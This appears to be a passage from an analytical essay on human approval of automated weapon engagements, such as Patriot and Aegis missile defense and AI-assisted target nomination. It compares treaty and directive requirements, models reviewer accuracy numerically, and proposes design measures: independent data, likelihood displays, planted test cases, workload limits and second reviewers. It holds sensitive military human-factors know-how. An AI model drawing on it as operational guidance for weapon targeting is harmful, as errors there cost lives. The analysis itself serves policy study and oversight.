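### Whether a fixed rule would help

The US case for flexibility is strongest in missile defense. A treaty that required a person to approve each interceptor could make Patriot too slow against a mass attack. Hawley made the same objection to the Air Force's restrictions in 2003. The case is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings, where a delay usually matters little.

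Flexibility also has a drawback in both settings. If no rule defines what level of judgment is inappropriate, a commander can hardly fall short of the standard. Campaigners try to avoid empty approvals by demanding "meaningful" human control, but Just Security finds that phrase equally ambiguous. If approving each target were enough for meaningful control, the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would qualify.

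Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and shifting responsibility for errors onto the people overseeing them. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

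The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons fits this critique closely, since officials accept a human operator in place of a senior review. However, Green studied civilian government, where an agency can often choose not to use an algorithm, whereas a navy under missile attack may have no better option than a weapon its crew can barely supervise.

A defender of imperfect rules can argue that such rules still do some good. A named person has to approve each attack, which gives investigators a place to start and may make that person more careful. Requiring a human decision also limits how fast a force can strike, and new information may arrive during the delay, as it may have before US forces could board the Chinese ship.

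The strength of this reply depends on how long each approval takes. Checks as brief as those reported in Gaza barely slow an attack. Holding an officer responsible is also of limited use if the officer never saw the evidence and so cannot explain much to an investigator. The reply justifies keeping an approval rule where the alternative is no human decision at all, but not exempting a weapon from other checks because the rule exists.

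The table compares what the texts demand of the authorization step itself.

| Text | Does it set a time for review? | Does it require independent information? | Does it require evidence of the person's performance? | Does it guarantee that a refusal stops the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (1977) | No | Only as far as feasible checks would include it | No | No, but attackers must cancel if a mistake becomes apparent |
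| "Positive human control" (older US requirement) | No | No | No | Unclear without a definition |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | No, but operators must get feedback on the system's status | Partly, through certified training and, for some autonomous weapons, a demonstration before fielding | Only for semi-autonomous weapons, and another unit could still attack |
| UN expert group's report (September 2026) | No, not binding | No, not binding | No, not binding | No, not binding |
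| ICRC's two proposed additions (August 2026) | No | No | No | No, but they would prohibit some attacks even if an operator approved |

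## How to design an authorization step that can stop a wrong attack

Because few rules specify how well a person must judge a nomination, the people who design the authorization step and train its crews largely determine whether it works. The old US requirement for "positive human control" had no clear definition. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) proposes that a firing decision counts as controlled only if it rests on "conscious problem solving and discernment" and not on uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. But a crew can think hard about a misleading screen and still approve the wrong target, so the design has to start with what the crew can see.

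### Information the machine has not used

A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion cannot catch its mistakes. The reviewer needs information that would still be right if the machine's input were wrong. This could come from a flight schedule or a recent satellite image, but not from a second screen showing the same radar data.

In the missile example, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 who considers both mistakes equally bad approves 3.7 of the 4.1 friendly aircraft. Adding an independent source with a d′ of 2 would raise the reviewer's combined d′ to √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06. The reviewer would then approve only about one friendly aircraft, but would refuse 8 percent of real missiles instead of 4 percent. To gain as much from the original evidence alone, the reviewer would have to study it 17 times as long.

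Extra information can also help crews that have stopped believing their alarms. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that people were less prone to the cry-wolf effect when they could check alarms against raw data. But checking takes time and attention, so a crew absorbed in one track may neglect the others. Outside sources can fail or go out of date, so the display should show how old each source's data is.

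### Likelihoods instead of a single label

A "hostile" symbol looks the same whether the machine is nearly certain or barely over its threshold. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative called the likelihood alarm display, which shows how probable it is that an alarm is true. Participants did a tracking task while they watched a set of four numbers for signs of a signal. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

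*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people with likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall but are better at responding to the true ones. The benefit was clearest under high workload. But Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a middle warning level, so a designer has to test a graded display on the actual task.

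Confidence labels mainly help by letting reviewers spend more time on doubtful nominations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that a reviewer has 1,000 minutes. If every nomination has the same label, each gets one minute. Now suppose the machine marks 800 as "high confidence," of which 8 are wrong, and 200 as "low confidence," of which 92 are wrong. The reviewer can spend 15 seconds on each of the 800 and four minutes on each of the 200. By the square-root rule, this doubles d′ for the low-confidence group, which contains nearly all the errors, and halves it for the high-confidence group.

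The drawback is less protection against errors the machine makes confidently. The displayed likelihood can also be wrong if it assumes the wrong base rate. In the missile example, 99.5 percent of nominations are right during the attack with 900 missiles, but only 68 percent are right in the campaign with nine. A display set up for the larger attack would still show near-certainty in the smaller campaign.

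### Planted wrong nominations

Crews that almost never see a wrong nomination get little practice at refusing one. Airport screeners have a similar problem because they rarely see a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the inserted images.

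Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown over four years to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted images are therefore a useful measure of skill.

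Planted images also overstate how well the screeners detect threats. In covert tests, the screeners detected only 79 percent of the items, a lower rate than for planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. Screeners may also recognize images they have seen before. Hawley and colleagues warn that trainees in military exercises likewise recognize a scenario after about three uses and begin to "game" it.

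Laboratory experiments suggest that planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted cases raised detection of rare targets from 68 to 76 percent. Participants looked sooner at items that resembled the type of target planted most often, though they did not inspect more items. In another of the experiments, detection improved even for a type that made up a fifth of the planted cases. Because the benefit is mostly limited to the types planted, a force should plant many kinds of error, such as dead transponders, interference tracks, outdated buildings and misidentified people.

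Crews could instead practice in short bursts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Caruso and colleagues note that the change in people's criterion for reporting a target persisted when targets became rare again. A crew might therefore benefit from a burst of simulated errors just before a watch.

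Bursts also increased false alarms in Wolfe's work, but Becker and colleagues found no reliable increase with either bursts or scattered cases. The disagreement matters because a false alarm in these experiments corresponds to a weapon crew refusing to fire on a real missile. Exercises should include plenty of real attacks and score both kinds of mistake.

Planting errors in a live system is much riskier for a weapon than for a baggage scanner. If the crew fails the test, the software must block the launch without fail. A crew that expects tests may also dismiss a real missile as a test. Airport screeners can check the bag again after a planted image disappears, but a missile crew may not have time for a second look. It is safer to do most of this practice in simulators.

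### Workload limits and minimum review times

A limit on nominations per reviewer keeps reviews from getting shorter when a machine produces nominations faster. If each review should take 10 minutes and an analyst has six hours a day for reviews, the limit is 36 a day. A force that wants to process 1,000 nominations a day then needs 28 analysts. With only 10, it can review 360 properly and leave 640 waiting, or exceed the limit and spend 3.6 minutes on each. The limit protects people only if unreviewed nominations stay unapproved.

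Breaks matter too. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes. Neither figure applies directly to weapon crews, but they are reason to think a busy reviewer needs relief well before the end of a normal shift.

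A minimum review time, such as disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds, is meant to stop reflexive approvals, but it may achieve little by itself. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before responding did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at also did not make their searches more thorough. A timer is more likely to help if the reviewer has a specific check to complete while it runs.

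When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, these limits mainly add expense and delay. But a minimum review time of even 30 seconds could be fatal for a crew that has 10 seconds to respond to a missile.

### A judgment or a reason from the reviewer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. A designer can instead have reviewers classify each track before they see the machine's answer. The display has to include some tracks that the machine has not nominated, because otherwise reviewers know that the machine considers every track a target. Adding 50 ordinary tracks to every 100 nominations would increase the reviewers' work by half.

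Holbrook and colleagues' participants committed to an answer first and still usually changed it when a robot disagreed at random. A disagreement should therefore go to another reviewer, so that the first cannot settle it by switching answers. This could create many referrals, because a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the peaks would mistake 16 percent of real missiles for something else. The method therefore suits planned strikes better than missile defense.

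Asking operators for a written reason is easier, but they can fill in a log entry without thinking. Entering "matches threat profile" can become as automatic as pressing a button. It might be better to ask them what evidence most strongly suggests that the target is wrong.

Becker and colleagues describe two experiments that show the promise and limits of such a question. Taylor and colleagues asked searchers to select the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people frequently selected it. But when Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to select an item and then decide whether it was a target, the effect returned. A reviewer might likewise point to a missing transponder reply from a friendly corridor and then explain it away. No experiment has established whether the question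 would reduce wrong approvals of weapon targets.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch wrong nominations that the first one missed. If two reviewers judge independently, each approves 20 percent of wrong nominations, and both must approve, only 4 percent of wrong nominations get through. Requiring both approvals also blocks slightly more right nominations. If each reviewer approves 98 percent of those, about 96 percent get through.

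Two reviewers can stop fewer wrong nominations than one if each relies on the other to catch mistakes. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone would approve about 20 percent of wrong nominations. If two reviewers become less careful and each approves 50 percent, 25 percent get through even when their judgments are independent. If the second signs whatever the first has approved, 50 percent get through. With independent judgments, the pair does better than the lone reviewer as long as each approves less than about 45 percent.

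The experimental evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed fewer targets than individuals in a simulated mammogram task. Wolfe and colleagues found that a second searcher did not help with rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

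Giving the two reviewers different jobs may work better than giving them the same one. In an experiment by Menneer and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type than when one person searched for all of them. One member of a weapon crew could look for evidence that a track is friendly while another checks whether the sensors are working. Neither should see the other's conclusion before recording their own. On the Vincennes, the two people who acted after the captain turned the key had heard the same false reports he had, so they added little protection.

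### Limits set in advance

When a crew has only seconds to respond, the useful human decision may have to come before the target appears. Commanders can limit in advance where a weapon fires automatically, for how long, and at what types of target. Aegis already has a version of this in its Auto-Special mode, which fires at threats that meet preset parameters unless a person stops it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*).

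Such limits can outperform a human reviewer. Suppose planners in the missile example route 90 percent of friendly sorties away from the zone where Patriot fires automatically. The expected number of wrong nominations falls from 4.1 to 0.41, and no real missiles are refused. Without rerouting, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers both mistakes equally bad would approve attacks on an average of 1.1 friendly aircraft and refuse to engage 8 percent of real missiles.

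But pilots lose freedom to maneuver, and a damaged aircraft may need the shortest way home. Restricting target types also leaves gaps in the defense. If the battery that shot down the Tornado had not been allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles, the Tornado would have survived, but a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery.

Early decisions also go out of date. A commander may approve automatic fire in an empty sector an hour before friendly jets return through it. The permission should expire after a short time or when a friendly flight is due to enter the area. The person who grants it needs to be able to judge the expected traffic as well as the threat, because approving a zone without checking who will be in it means approving attacks in advance without properly reviewing them.

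### Visible faults and protected refusals

A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy when the ship's IFF equipment is broken, as it was on the Gettysburg. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned of this possibility and recommended getting as many air units as possible to look at the contact, but instructed crews to assume it was an enemy if time was short. The warning was sound, but crews also need to know whether their own equipment is working at the time. A display could show when the ship last received a correct reply from an aircraft it knew to be friendly.

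Besides showing sensor faults, the system should show on the control itself what will happen next, such as "ready: will fire automatically." The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently did not know that the system would do this. Too many warnings would bring back alarm fatigue, so the most prominent ones should be about faults that change what the evidence about the current target means.

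The system should also prevent a refusal from being bypassed later. It should send the refusal to every unit that could attack the same target, and should not nominate that target again without new evidence. A refused target may turn out to be real, so there has to be a way to reopen a case, but whoever reopens it should see the earlier objection.

Commanders can undermine all this if they treat refusals as failures. Hawley and colleagues describe "high-reliability organizations," such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines, which study near misses for signs of deeper problems and let the people with the most expertise make decisions regardless of rank. They admit that these organizations are hard to imitate, and that several had to build subcultures at odds with their parent organizations.

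### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley gives three requirements for the prudent use of highly automated weapons:

1. **Users must accept that the system can fail.** They should build trust gradually and learn in which situations it deserves closer scrutiny.
2. **Users need a high level of expertise.** They develop it through hands-on training with difficult cases, not by repeating routines.
3. **Developers must be able to revise the design as they learn how people use it.** Military programs usually fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the serious testing until the system is almost finished.

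Expertise is the hardest of these for a force already in the field to provide. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months of training and unit experience. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller who guides aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. They did not claim that either comparison showed how long Patriot training should be, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether eight months is enough.

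The other remedies can be fixed in time only if there is a requirement to revise the design. If crews cannot tell friendly aircraft from missiles on a prototype display, engineers can still change the display. After the weapon enters service, the Army may have to compensate for the poor display with more training.

### Testing the step with 59 wrong nominations

A force can test its authorization step by giving a crew simulated nominations whose correct answers the force already knows. Suppose it wants to show that the crew approves fewer than 5 percent of wrong nominations. If the true rate were 5 percent, the crew would refuse each wrong nomination with probability 0.95 and *n* in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 percent for 58 nominations and 4.8 percent for 59. A crew that refuses 59 out of 59 wrong nominations therefore supports the claim with 95 percent confidence.

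| Wrong approval rate to rule out | Refusals in a row needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 |
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because a crew that approves only 2 percent of wrong nominations has a 30 percent chance of refusing all 59. A longer test is fairer because it leaves room for mistakes. One wrong approval in 93 or two in 124 supports the same conclusion as none in 59. The force has to choose the length beforehand, since a crew that may keep going until its record looks good enough will pass too easily.

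Someone who refuses everything would also pass a test made up only of wrong nominations, so the test must include right ones too. Approving all 59 right nominations in a test would support the claim that a person approves more than 95 percent of them. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so we cannot tell from their airport scores whether a screener with a high detection rate was skilled or just suspicious of everything.

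If half the test nominations are wrong, the crew will expect errors and look harder than it would on a normal watch. But at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a test with 59 wrong nominations would need about 2,000 nominations in total. A force could spread the test over many exercises, as long as the crew, software and display stay the same. It could also pool results from several crews, but that would measure only their average and might hide a crew that approves everything.

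The calculation assumes that the 59 cases are independent and resemble the errors the machine will make in use. If all 59 are friendly jets with dead transponders, the result doesn't show how well crews would catch false tracks from radar interference. The test also has to reproduce the real time limit, workload and equipment faults. Even then, the gap between results on planted images and in covert tests at the airport suggests that crews will do worse in the field.

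A crew that exactly met both 5 percent limits would have a d′ of about 3.3. The reviewer who reaches a d′ of 2 in 60 seconds would need about 162 seconds to reach 3.3. Many air defense crews will never have that long, and it is better for a force to learn this in a simulator than to assume that its crews can meet the limits.

### Real attacks and the saturation argument

The main objection to a stricter authorization step is that it will let real attacks through. This is correct if "stricter" means only that crews must refuse more often. In the missile example, more refusals could raise the total loss. Barring Patriot crews from firing without Air Force permission in 2003 carried a similar risk.

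The objection is weaker against changes that improve the evidence or keep friendly aircraft away from the weapon. A crew with a working data link can approve more attacks on missiles while approving fewer on friendly aircraft. So designers should try these changes before they add delays or tell crews to be more suspicious.

Automatic fire can be safer for the people being defended when a saturation attack sends more missiles than a crew can handle one by one. Hawley argues that operators who must approve each shot could be overwhelmed. Operators who only supervise can cause the same problem if they trust the system too little and keep interfering.

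Suppose 30 missiles arrive within five minutes and each approval takes 20 seconds. The crew can approve 15 shots, which leaves 15 missiles unopposed. If wrong nominations are as rare as in the example with 900 missiles, automatic fire would engage all 30 missiles and attack an average of 0.14 friendly aircraft. The delay from approving each shot would not be justified even if the reviewer made no mistakes. A commander could still make one decision for the whole attack by switching to automatic fire for a few minutes in a defined area.

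The argument depends on the attack being as large and as easy to recognize as the commander believes. Patriot units in 2003 stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, even though nine missiles in 30 days were not a saturation attack. Mixed attacks are harder still, because many friendly aircraft can be flying among the threats, as the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait showed. In those conditions, automatic fire may be justified against ballistic missiles even when it is not justified against anything that resembles an aircraft.

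Armies that generate their own target lists cannot borrow this argument, because they set the pace themselves.
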